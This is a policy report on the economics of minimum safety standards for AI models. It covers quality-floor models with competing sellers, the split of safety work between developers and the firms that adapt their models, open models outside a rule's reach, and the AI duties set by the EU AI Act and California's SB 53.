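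In Ronnen's model, a floor helps buyers largely by making sellers cut their prices. That effect is weaker when sellers compete by choosing quantities rather than prices. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that in that case even a mild floor lowers the combined welfare of buyers and sellers. In Pezzino's figures, both products still become safer and buyers still gain as a group, but both sellers lose, and their combined losses exceed the buyers' gain.

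With three sellers, if the middle one raises its quality to get further from the lowest seller, it comes closer to the highest. Scarpa (1998) found that under price competition the middle seller raises its quality anyway. The top seller then lowers its quality, because price competition has made the top position less profitable. All three sellers lose profit, buyers gain, and combined welfare falls slightly. The average quality of products sold also falls.

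The fall in average quality is a weaker objection to floors than it sounds, because its cause is fairly harmless. Some customers move to cheaper products, and people who used to buy nothing now buy the cheapest one. If every product kept its share of buyers, the average would rise, because in Pezzino's figures for this market each 1-point rise in the floor raises the middle seller's quality by 0.23 points and lowers the top seller's by only 0.06. When non-buyers are counted as zero, average quality across everyone rises.

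Those new customers make the world safer if they gave up a more dangerous product for a weakly protected chatbot, but they take on a new risk if they used no chatbot before.

Pezzino also studied three sellers that compete in quantities. Under a floor, the top seller raises its quality very slightly, the middle one lowers its quality slightly, and average quality rises. Combined welfare still falls because all three sellers earn less.

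A floor that two sellers can easily meet may be too high for a third. In the price-competition model, the third seller's safety level is about 0.0095, and it leaves the market once the floor passes about 0.019. A floor of 0.06 would reduce three sellers to two. The share of people who buy nothing would rise from 9% to 20%, but average safety over everyone would still increase slightly, from 0.147 to 0.152.

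These welfare totals count sellers' profits equally with buyers' gains, but a national government may not care about the profits of foreign firms. Pezzino finds that leaving those profits out reverses most of the three-seller results. A floor then raises the country's welfare unless the only foreign seller is the lowest-quality one. A government whose citizens mostly use foreign AI models therefore has more reason to set a floor than one that hosts the leading developers.

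### When products also differ in other ways

A more serious risk to average safety arises when buyers have favourite brands. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, models two sellers at opposite ends of a street, so that each has some customers who naturally prefer it. Both sellers choose their quality, but one can improve it more cheaply than the other. Every customer buys one of the two products.

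Here the high-quality seller responds to a floor by lowering its quality. Brand preferences already soften price competition, so it doesn't need to stay far ahead of its rival to avoid a price war. It profits from improving its product mainly by winning customers and supporting a higher price. Once the floor has made the rival's product better, the high-quality seller has fewer customers and a lower price, so each further improvement earns it less.

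The table uses Garella's formulas and two of his examples, in which the less efficient seller pays twice as much for the same quality.

| | Stronger brand preferences, no floor | Stronger brand preferences, floor of 0.167 | Weaker brand preferences, no floor | Weaker brand preferences, floor of 0.306 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer product | 0.444 | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.356 |
| Less safe product | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.306 |
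| Share who buy the safer product | 67% | 62.5% | 83% | 53% |
| Average safety | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.472 | 0.332 |

In the first example, average safety falls by 3%, and only because some customers switch to the less safe product. In the second, it falls by 30%, mostly because the leader cuts its own safety. Customers who stay with the leader pay less, but the lower price doesn't make up for the reduced safety.

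The leader has less reason to lower its safety in response to a higher floor when people are more attached to their favourite brand. If brand preferences were four times as strong as in the second example, the leader would lower its safety by only 0.125 points for each 1-point rise in the floor, instead of 0.8. Garella's warning therefore applies most to products that people can easily switch between.

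Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, reach a similar result in a model with no price competition and fixed market shares. The more efficient seller still lowers its quality when a floor makes its rival improve. Average quality can fall if the better product dominates the market and the two products are close substitutes.

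### When buyers or regulators cannot see safety

All these results assume that buyers know how safe each product is. If they don't, a floor can make their beliefs more accurate as well as making the products safer. In the earlier example of careful and careless models that users can't tell apart, careful developers withdrew because users would pay only for average safety. A floor that kept careless models off the market would let users pay for a careful model, confident that they were getting one.

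*Minimum Quality Standards and consumers' information* (Garella and Petrakis, 2004) shows that a floor can raise quality even if both sellers already exceed it. In the model, some buyers judge a product's quality correctly, while others think it is much worse than it is. A floor assures the second group that quality is at least that high, so demand rises and each seller earns more by improving its product. Suppose half of buyers wrongly think a product has a safety level of zero, when both sellers provide 1.09. Under one set of demand conditions, a floor of 1 leads both sellers to raise their safety to 1.15.

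Both sellers earn more, which may explain why producers sometimes ask for standards. Well-informed buyers usually lose, because they already knew the products were safe and now pay more. In their model, Garella and Petrakis find that combined welfare rises for more than 92% of the possible combinations of how similar the products are and how many buyers judge them correctly. This figure is not the probability that a real floor would help.

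In Garella's earlier paper, however, if buyers distrust only a newcomer, a floor improves their opinion of it, and the established leader responds by lowering its own quality. Certificates are another option. They let a seller show that its quality exceeds a threshold, without banning products that fall below it. Macedoni (2021) finds that both standards and certificates can improve welfare when buyers can't see quality.

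The regulator can also have inaccurate information about quality. Chen and Serfes study a regulator that measures quality with some error and fines sellers in proportion to how far they appear to fall below the floor. A seller well below the floor may prefer to pay the fine, so a tighter rule puts the most pressure on whichever seller is near the floor.

Suppose test scores can be up to two points too high or too low, with small errors more common than large ones, and the government raises the floor from 6 to 7. A careful developer whose product's true score is 7.5 used to fail 3% of tests and now fails 28%, so it has a strong new reason to improve. A careless developer at 4.5 used to fail 97% and now fails all of them, so its reason to improve hardly changes. Both may become safer, but the careful one improves more. Chen and Serfes find that if the floor is already strict, raising it can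 widen the gap between the products. Price competition then weakens, prices per unit of quality rise, and fewer people buy.

The next table compares the models for a safety floor that doesn't drive anyone out of the market. Its welfare column covers the welfare of buyers and sellers but not third parties.

| Assumption | Top quality | Average quality of products sold | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
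| Two sellers, fixed cost of quality, price competition (Ronnen) | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Cost per customer, everyone buys (Ecchia and Lambertini) | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Cost per customer, some buy nothing (example based on Kuhn) | Unchanged, at the limit | Rises | Falls |
| Two sellers, competition in quantities (Valletti) | Rises slightly | Rises | Falls |
| Three sellers, price competition (Scarpa) | Falls slightly | Falls | Falls slightly |
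| Three sellers, competition in quantities (Pezzino) | Rises slightly | Rises | Falls |
| Buyers also have favourite brands (Garella) | Falls | Rises or falls | Rises or falls |
| Some buyers underrate quality (Garella and Petrakis) | Rises | Rises | Usually rises |
| Regulator measures quality with error (Chen and Serfes) | Rises | Rises | Some buyers lose if the floor is strict |

### What changes when strangers bear the harm

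A floor that makes buyers and sellers worse off can still be worthwhile if it protects other people. Ronnen makes this point about safety products. In the example based on Kuhn's model, the floor cost buyers and sellers $23 per 100 people but raised total safety in use from 110 units to 126. The floor is worth having if each added unit prevents more than about $1.44 a month of expected harm to other people.

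*Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) gives an example in which sellers compete in quantities, the case where Valletti's result counts against a floor. Raising the lower quality from 0.090 to 0.099 leaves buyers and sellers worse off by 0.00033 in total, but pollution falls by 0.00039, so society is slightly better off.

The pollution in that example depends only on how many products people buy, so the floor helps by reducing sales. With AI, a floor could reduce harm both by lowering the number of people who use the models and by making each model less likely to help someone do damage. Lower use reduces harm only if the people who stop buying don't switch to an exempt model.

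A large externality also changes how much harm a seller's exit does. In the two-seller model, buyers and sellers together lose about 10% when a high floor leaves only one seller. If the departed seller's model had been helping people attack hospitals, ending that help could outweigh the loss. Counting non-buyers as zero would leave out this benefit, since people without an AI model can't use one to hurt strangers.

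If a floor makes the most popular model less safe, as in Garella's result, people who don't use it also lose, so the externality counts against the floor.

### How leading sellers influence the rule

Sellers' earlier choices can affect where a regulator sets the floor. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, found that if the high-quality seller commits to a quality level before the government writes the rule, the government sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. The seller may then win praise for exceeding a standard that its early commitment kept low.

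The two-seller model shows one way this could happen. Suppose the regulator wants the highest floor that keeps both sellers in business. If it sets the floor before the sellers choose their safety levels simultaneously, it can set 0.096, and the leader chooses 0.264. If the leader has already committed to 0.24, its rival faces a competitor closer to it in safety and can't survive a floor above 0.094.

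The leader's profit rises slightly, from 0.0160 to 0.0161. The combined benefit to buyers and sellers falls from 0.0741 to 0.0709, and average safety over everyone falls from 0.172 to 0.159. The rule looks only slightly weaker, and most of the loss comes from the leader's lower safety level.

Lutz and colleagues warn about long delays between the passage of a law that calls for standards and the date those standards take effect. AI developers often publish safety policies while governments are still working out what to require. This gives developers a chance to influence the rules, although that may not be their reason for publishing.

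Early action can also lead to stricter rules. Thomas Lyon describes an example in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003). In 1988 the chemical company DuPont volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. This showed governments that substitutes were feasible, and in 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. DuPont had a large lead in making the substitutes, so it gained more than its competitors.

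Whole industries have more reason to act early to prevent regulation. Lyon argues that chemical companies created their Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster partly to discourage new rules. The public isn't necessarily worse off, because campaigners can still demand regulation if the voluntary measures fall short. A voluntary agreement among AI developers, such as the White House accord, could also discourage regulation, or lawmakers could take it as evidence that its measures are affordable enough to require.

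According to Puller (2006), a firm that finds a better way to comply may prompt a stricter rule, but that rule may hurt its rivals more. Suppose a developer finds a cheap way to block requests for help with weapons, and the government then requires that level of protection. Complying costs the developer $1 per customer and its rivals $4. The developer has a reason to publicise its method if the rivals' higher costs let it win customers or raise its price by more than $1.

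Berti and Falvey find that when buyers can't see quality before purchase, a floor can benefit both buyers and producers, but producers want a lower one than buyers do. Producers are better organised, so regulators may give their wishes too much weight.

A floor can also make it harder for sellers to fix prices. Ecchia and Lambertini find that when buyers are willing to pay enough for quality, a floor gives each seller more to gain by undercutting a secret price agreement. This is somewhat reassuring for competition authorities, who may worry when rivals meet to discuss safety.

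### How closely these markets resemble AI

Ronnen's model fits AI best in its treatment of costs, because much of what developers spend on safety is fixed. For a kind of safety that users want and can recognise, such as protection of their own data, a moderate floor could plausibly make all users better off.

Other features of the AI market make Ronnen's result less likely. The market has more than two developers, and their models appeal to different people. Some developers also run short of computing power, as Moonshot did in July 2026, so they have little reason to cut prices when a rival's model improves. Buyers would then miss much of the gain that Ronnen predicts.

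Garella's model better captures the variety among AI models, but its most alarming results depend on buyers switching easily. Businesses on OpenRouter that choose among similar models by price may do so, but people who are used to one chatbot are less likely to. Garella also assumes that sellers improve quality only to attract customers. A developer that fears lawsuits or a scandal has other reasons to keep its safeguards when a competitor catches up.

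Buyers' ignorance is probably the most realistic assumption in favour of a floor, because users can't judge much of a model's safety even after using it. But the regulator has to measure that safety instead. It can check fairly easily whether a developer trains on customers' conversations. Checking whether a model might escape human control would be much harder, since METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. For that kind of safety, Chen and Serfes's warning applies, and a strict numerical floor could put more pressure on careful developers near it than on careless ones far below it.

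Safeguards that protect strangers fit none of these models well, because customers will pay very little for them. Differences in these safeguards therefore do little to reduce price competition, and removing those differences would do little to increase it. The safest developer would have no commercial reason to extend its lead. The floor would still serve its purpose of making the other developers protect strangers better, but its other effects would depend on what compliance costs.

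A fixed compliance cost is hardest on small developers. If the required tests cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but more than 80% for one that earns $60 million. The small developer would probably leave the market even if its model were already safe enough to pass. A regulator could keep some small developers in the market by paying for the tests or by requiring fewer of them for less capable models.

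## Floors on model developers and floors on the firms that adapt models

When an adapter builds a product on a developer's model, a law can set a safety floor for the model, the finished product, or both. A floor on one firm can also change how much safety work the other does.

Laufer and colleagues found that a floor on the adapter alone can make the finished product less safe than no floor at all if it is set at or below the safety level the product would have reached anyway. Their model builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), in which a developer and an adapter agree on how to share revenue and then invest one after the other.

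### How a floor on the adapter can backfire

In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety, so it must be a kind they value, such as protection from bad advice. The developer brings the model to safety level D and the adapter raises it to F. Revenue equals F, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer's profit = F/2 − D²

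Adapter's profit = F/2 − (F − D)²

Without a law, the adapter adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, because going further would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The finished product reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose the government now requires the finished product to reach 0.49. The product already meets this requirement, but the rule lets the developer supply no safety and leave the adapter to provide the whole 0.49. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises to 0.245. The adapter's profit falls to 0.0049, but it still brings the product up to 0.49 because it would earn zero by walking away.

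Before the law, the developer had no reason to do this, because the adapter would still have added only 0.25. The product would have stayed at 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125. With the floor, the adapter must fill whatever gap the developer leaves.

In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares this to food inspection. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers can relax their own checks.

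A developer that supplies nothing earns half the floor, so it prefers to supply nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore lowers the product's safety to the floor itself. The reduction is 2% for a floor of 0.49 and about 25% for one just above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 have no effect.

The damage also depends on how the firms share revenue. Harmful floors start at 0.45 if the developer gets 20% of revenue and at about 0.30 if it gets 80%. In the 80% case, the most harmful floor lowers safety by 39%.

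The two firms might renegotiate their shares once they know the law. With a floor of 0.49, Laufer and colleagues calculate that their joint profit is highest when the developer takes 87.75% of revenue. The developer then supplies 0.245, almost as much as before, but the product still ends up at 0.49. The adapter earns nothing, so it would presumably want a separate payment before agreeing. If the firms always choose the shares that maximise their joint profit, the problem in this example is smaller but remains, with harmful floors starting at about 0.44 and a largest loss of about 12%.

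### Floors that let each firm rely on the other

The same model has floors that raise safety and both firms' profits. The table shows what happens with equal revenue shares.

| Floor | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Finished product | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
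| 1.0 on the adapter | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Floors on both firms double the product's safety and raise each firm's profit by a third. Both firms would like this result without a law, but neither can trust the other to do its part. Once the developer has supplied 0.5, the adapter earns a profit of 0.313 if it adds 0.25, but a profit of only 0.25 if it adds the 0.5 it promised. The developer expects the adapter to break the promise, which would leave the developer with a profit of 0.125, so it doesn't supply 0.5. The law acts as a *commitment device*, which lets each firm count on the other's contribution.

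A floor of 1.0 on the adapter alone makes the product just as safe, but the developer takes all the profit and supplies only enough safety to keep the adapter from leaving the deal. A floor on the developer alone has the opposite effect on profits, because the adapter gets a safer model without doing more work.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation. In Ronnen's model, by contrast, a floor helps buyers mostly at the sellers' expense. The results differ because Ronnen's sellers compete with each other, while the developer and adapter make one product together.

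A private contract could sometimes have the same effect as the law. For example, the developer could require a safety level of 1.0 for access to its model. Laufer and colleagues allow only contracts that divide revenue in fixed proportions, and they acknowledge that other contracts might work better. The law is most useful when the developer can't enforce the contract or can't check how safe the adapter's product is, though a regulator may have the same trouble checking.

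### How general the results are

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these kinds of costs, some weak floor on the adapter lowers safety however the firms divide revenue, as long as both get a share. A floor just below the product's existing level costs the developer almost no revenue but lets it cut a substantial amount of work. A floor above the existing level can't lower safety if both firms stay in business, because the product has to meet it. A floor that binds only the developer doesn't lower safety either.

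They prove a matching result for floors on both the developer and the firm that adapts its model. If the law raises the developer's contribution to safety slightly and the finished product's safety by twice as much, both firms earn more.

Customers also pay for performance, so Laufer and colleagues add it as a second attribute. When performance and safety are equally expensive, a firm's cost is the square of the performance it adds, plus the square of the safety it adds, plus 2c times the product of the two. Work on one attribute makes work on the other more expensive if c is positive and cheaper if c is negative.

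Some weak floor on the adapter still backfires if c is low enough that both firms would invest in both attributes without a law. This requires c below 1 if customers pay equally for the two attributes, and below 0.2 if they pay only a fifth as much for safety as for performance. In the second case, the proof that floors on both firms raise profits also requires c above −0.2. Below that, safety work and performance work help each other enough that the market may already reward enough of both, and a further requirement may not raise profits.

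In one example, a developer supplies a model to firms that adapt it for healthcare, law and finance. A safety floor on those firms alone makes all three products less safe. A floor on the developer alone makes all three slightly safer, and floors on both keep that gain and make the least safe product safer still.

Revenue from performance can also make it easier for the developer to leave safety to the adapter. If c is zero and customers pay equally for both attributes, the adapter earns enough from performance to take on more safety work. The developer can then supply no safety under any adapter floor between 0.375 and 0.75, compared with 0.50 when safety is the only attribute. Floors between 0.50 and 0.75 still make the product safer, but the adapter does all the safety work.

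A floor can't make things worse if firms would invest nothing in safety without a law. Customers pay almost nothing for safeguards that protect strangers, so a weak floor on adapters would displace little market-driven investment in them. It could still do harm if developers provide those safeguards for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, and then decide to leave them to the adapters.

### Why floors do not backfire in Tsoy's model

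In Tsoy's model, where adapters top up the developer's safety training to reach a target of their own, neither kind of floor lowers safety.

A legal floor for finished products changes nothing if it is below that target. If it is above, adapters do more training, and the developer does at least as much as before.

A floor on the developer can't make products less safe, but it makes them safer only if it is above the adapters' own safety target. This is because adapters respond to the floor by doing less training themselves.

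Such a rule can still save money. In the earlier example, the developer refused to do training that would cost it $60 and save five adapters $20 each. A law requiring the training would leave the industry as a whole $40 better off, though the developer would lose $10.

Strict floors have a different danger in Tsoy's analysis. One on finished products can make adapters stop using the model, and one on the developer can drive it out of the market. Suppose AI would save an adapter $180,000 a year before safety costs. Each unit of safety data costs $400, and accidents cost the adapter $800,000 divided by the square root of the number of units it has.

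| Units of safety data | Cost of accidents | Cost of training | Gain left from using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the adapter's own choice) | $80,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 200 (moderate floor) | $56,600 | $80,000 | $43,400 |
| 400 (strict floor) | $40,000 | $160,000 | −$20,000 |

The moderate floor reduces accidents by 29% and still leaves the adapter some money to pay the developer's fee. Under the strict floor, the adapter would do better without AI. Whether giving up AI is a loss for society depends on what replaces the model and on how much the accidents harmed the adapter's customers, which this calculation leaves out.

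### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost curve and to how they treat bargaining and competition among adapters. Changing one assumption at a time shows that either the cost curve or the timing of fees can explain it.

In Laufer and colleagues' simple case, the adapter adds 0.25 however much the developer has done, so a developer that does less gets a less safe product and less revenue. A floor on the adapter removes that penalty. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of data costs an adapter the same amount, and the unit's value depends only on the total amount of data. The adapter therefore makes up any shortfall by the developer even without a law, and a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity. Tsoy gets the same result with other accident curves, as long as extra data always helps but with diminishing returns.

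The two models also differ in when the firms settle what the developer will earn. In Laufer and colleagues' simple case, the developer gets half the revenue regardless of who did the safety work. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after the developer finishes training, so the more work it leaves to adapters, the less it can charge them.

Suppose the costs are the same as in Laufer and colleagues' model, but the firms negotiate a flat fee after the developer has invested, splitting the remaining gain equally. Without a law, the developer supplies 0.25. The adapter adds 0.50, because it now keeps all the revenue from any further improvement, and the product reaches 0.75. The developer earns 0.1875. Under a legal floor of 0.74, a developer that supplied nothing would earn only 0.096, because the adapter's extra costs would reduce the gain they split. The developer therefore stays at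 0.25, and the floor has no effect.

Competition among adapters probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. In Tsoy's model, it changes the level of safety that adapters aim for, but an adapter without rivals would still add safety until it reached its own target. Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition would change their results. Competition among developers may matter more, since an adapter that has to do all the safety work could switch to a developer that does its share.

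A better alternative protects an adapter's profit much more than it protects the product's safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the adapter stays with the developer as long as it doesn't lose money. If it could instead earn 0.1 by using an open model, then under a floor of 0.49 the developer would have to supply about 0.11 to keep it as a customer, but the product's safety would still be 0.49.

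### What data would decide between them

The most useful evidence would show how adapters respond when a developer's model becomes more or less safe. Developers replace their models often, so researchers could test the same adapters' products before and after a change, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. If a model's score on a safety test fell by 10 points and the finished products' scores also fell by 10, adapters would be behaving as Laufer and colleagues assume. If the products' scores stayed the same, Tsoy's model would fit better.

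Contracts would provide evidence on fees. Developers usually sell access to models that already exist, which resembles Tsoy's timing. But many adapters pay a posted price per token without negotiating it. If that price hardly changes when a developer does less safety work, the developer keeps the savings, and backfiring becomes more plausible.

Researchers would also have to check both models' assumption that adapters never make a model less safe. Real adapters sometimes do. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared original models with versions that developers or others had trained further on medical material. The UltraMedical family became consistently safer, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, and there was no significant benefit overall. Training on clinical questions may teach a model to follow instructions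 more readily and so weaken its refusals.

Even harmless training data can have this effect. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested hundreds of models trained further on similar harmless material in nine languages. How safety changed depended on the training and test languages, and the changes had little to do with how capable the models were. A firm that adapts a model and checks only whether its product still works well could therefore miss the damage.

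### Rules on uses and rules on models

A rule on uses, such as a safety standard for medical chatbots, mainly binds the firms that adapt models. It can catch damage that these firms do, which a test of the developer's original model would miss. It also suits harms to users that depend on the setting, since a medical software company knows more about clinical notes than a general-purpose developer does.

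In both economic models, such a rule makes products safer if the floor is above their existing level of safety and the firms stay in business. If Laufer and colleagues are right, a cautious regulator does harm by setting the floor slightly below existing practice, which would be harmless in Tsoy's model.

A uniform floor can be weak in one field and strong in another. Suppose that without a law, products would reach a safety level of 0.50 in one field but only 0.30 in another, because customers there pay less for safety. Suppose also that each field has its own developer and that the firms share revenue equally. A floor of 0.45 on adapters then lowers safety to 0.45 in the first field and raises it to 0.45 in the second. If the fields are the same size, average safety rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but users in the first field are less protected than they would be without the law.

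Firms at the end of the chain may also be unable to manage risks that others created. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers may keep information confidential or not know about a risk, and that some risks appear only when several firms' technologies interact. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly draws on the economics of accident law to argue that if several firms can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them without liability encourages that firm to do too little to prevent it.

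A rule on models binds developers, who are far fewer to supervise than the firms that adapt models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that direct rules for adapters could be hard to apply and could stifle innovation, because adapters are numerous and varied. It predicts that regulators will need to require developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, for example by restricting which changes adapters can make. Developers can feasibly do this for a closed model, but it is much harder for an open one.

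Rules on models are also better suited to protecting third parties. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may use the developer's own chatbot and never deal with an adapter. Adapters also have little commercial reason to protect third parties, so they would probably not top up the developer's safety work as they do in Tsoy's model. Stricter requirements for developers would then make products safer instead of just moving work from one firm to another. But the requirements can be too strict. In Laufer and colleagues' simple case, a floor above about 0.68 on the developer alone would drive the developer out of the market.

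A law can also bind both firms. The EU AI Act does this by giving duties to firms along the chain, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Laufer's essay cautions that the backfiring model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law, but the model does suggest that a token requirement for developers would not be enough. In the simple case with a floor of 0.49 on the adapter, a floor of 0.10 on the developer leaves the finished product at 0.49. To keep the product at 0.50, the developer's floor has to be at least about 0.24, which is almost as much as the developer would have supplied without any law.

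## Floors that some models escape

The economic models of floors discussed so far assume that the law reaches every seller, but AI users often have options outside its reach. If a floor makes closed models more expensive or more likely to refuse, some users can download an open model, switch to a foreign service, or run a version with the safeguards removed. The effect on average safety then depends on how many users leave and how much safety they give up.

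### A closed model and a free open one

The following example, including its numbers, was invented for this report. One developer sells a closed model with safety s, which costs s² per user to supply. Anyone can use an equally capable open model with safety 0.1 for free. Users' taste for safety, θ, is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1.

A person buys the closed model if its extra safety is worth more to them than its price, so θ(s − 0.1) has to exceed P. The developer earns the most with a price halfway between its cost and the most that anyone would pay:

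P = (s − 0.1 + s²)/2

The share of people who buy is then [(s − 0.1) − s²]/[2(s − 0.1)], and everyone else uses the open model. If a floor f forces the developer above the level it would have chosen, average safety over all users is

0.1 + [(f − 0.1) − f²]/2.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.5 | Floor of 0.62 | Floor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the closed model | 0.379 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
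| Price of the closed model | 0.211 | 0.325 | 0.452 | 0.545 |
| Share who use it | 24% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Average safety over all users | 0.168 | 0.175 | 0.168 | 0.155 |
| Developer's profit | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

With a floor of 0.5, the 19% who stay gain 0.12 units of safety each, while the 5.5% who leave lose 0.28 each. Average safety rises slightly, and no other floor raises it more. A floor above 0.62 reduces average safety compared with having no floor, and above about 0.89 nobody buys the closed model.

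Any floor that binds in this example also reduces the developer's profit and its customers' combined net benefit, so it can be justified only by preventing harm to third parties or harm that users don't foresee. A floor of 0.5 costs the developer and its customers 0.0035 per person. It is worthwhile only if it prevents about 0.48 of harm to third parties for each unit by which it raises average safety. That is nearly as much as the average person would pay for a unit of safety for themselves.

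Competition among closed developers raises average safety but reduces how much a floor can add. If so many of them compete that every safety level is sold at cost, people with a θ above 0.4 buy a closed model with a safety level of θ/2, and the rest use the open one. Average safety is then 0.25 without a floor. Under a floor of 0.4, 27% of people get a safer model than they would have chosen, gaining 0.067 in safety on average, but 13% switch to the open model and lose an average of 0.133. These effects cancel out, as they do for every floor up to 0.5, and stricter floors lower average safety. The exact balance depends on the costs and tastes assumed here, but a floor can give many people safer models without raising average safety.

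### What would change the result

If compliance is a fixed cost, a stricter floor doesn't reduce the developer's share of users until it forces the developer to close. Suppose the developer pays s²/2 once, as in the earlier two-seller model, and additional users cost it nothing. It then serves half of all people whatever its safety level, and the other half use the open model, which has a safety level of 0.1. Without a floor, the developer chooses 0.25, and average safety is 0.175. A floor of 0.36 raises the average to 0.23. If the floor is slightly higher than 0.36, the developer can't recover its costs and closes, so everyone uses the open model and average safety falls to 0.1.

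Making the open model safer raises average safety far more than any floor on the closed one. If the open model's safety level were 0.2 instead of 0.1, average safety without a rule would be 0.224 instead of 0.168, a gain more than seven times that from the best floor when the open model is at 0.1. Floors would also help less, because the closed developer would already choose a safety level of 0.453 to differentiate its model from the free one. The best floor would raise the average by only about 0.001, and any floor above 0.547 would lower it.

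The result is worse if people who use the open model do more harm than its safety level implies, perhaps because nobody can cut off those who misuse it. Suppose each user of a closed model causes third parties harm equal to one minus the model's safety. If the open model's users each cause 15% more than this formula gives, a floor of 0.5 no longer reduces total harm. If they cause over 31% more, every floor increases it. This assumes that people who switch become as dangerous as the open model's existing users. If most people with harmful aims already use models with few safeguards, the floor mainly drives away harmless customers and does less damage.

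A government could try to remove the open model. In the example, the closed developer would then choose a safety level of 0.333 and serve a third of the public. Average safety among people who still used AI would double, but everyone else would have no AI, and people's combined net benefit would fall by 68%. The developer's profit would more than double, from 0.016 to 0.037. Closed developers therefore have a commercial reason to favour strict rules for open models, whether or not those rules are a good idea.

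### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

The basic duties mostly concern disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, developers must:

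- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to firms that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Additional duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualify, though a developer can contest this, and the Commission can add others. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires their developers to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. A duty to reduce risk goes further than disclosure, but the article sets no score that a model must reach.

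Open models are exempt from only some of these duties. If a developer releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, the first two basic duties don't apply. A developer outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission denies the exemption to developers who charge for the model, and models with systemic risk never qualify. The exemption therefore reduces paperwork for developers of less capable open models, but developers of the most capable ones have the same safety duties as if their models were closed.

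The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to reduce a serious risk, or request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

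The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the full limit as 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of its turnover, five times the highest rate for a large company.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with EU law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation. TechInformed noted that the original list had no Chinese companies, and the Commission's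 later list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which supply many of the leading open models. Developers that don't sign must still obey the law if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in another way.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, lets each developer write its own safety rules. Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, must write, implement and publish a framework for these models, according to CalMatters. They must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law requires serious safety incidents to be reported and protects employees who raise concerns.

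As signed, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Open models are not exempt, though a small developer of an open frontier model wouldn't have to publish a framework. California's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025) of up to $1 million per violation.

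Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) points out that developers must carry out their protocols as well as publish them. This makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law, but it also makes ambitious promises risky. Suppose one developer promises to test a new model for 20 days, another promises 40, and both test for 30. Only the developer that promised more has broken its commitment, even though both models are equally well tested.

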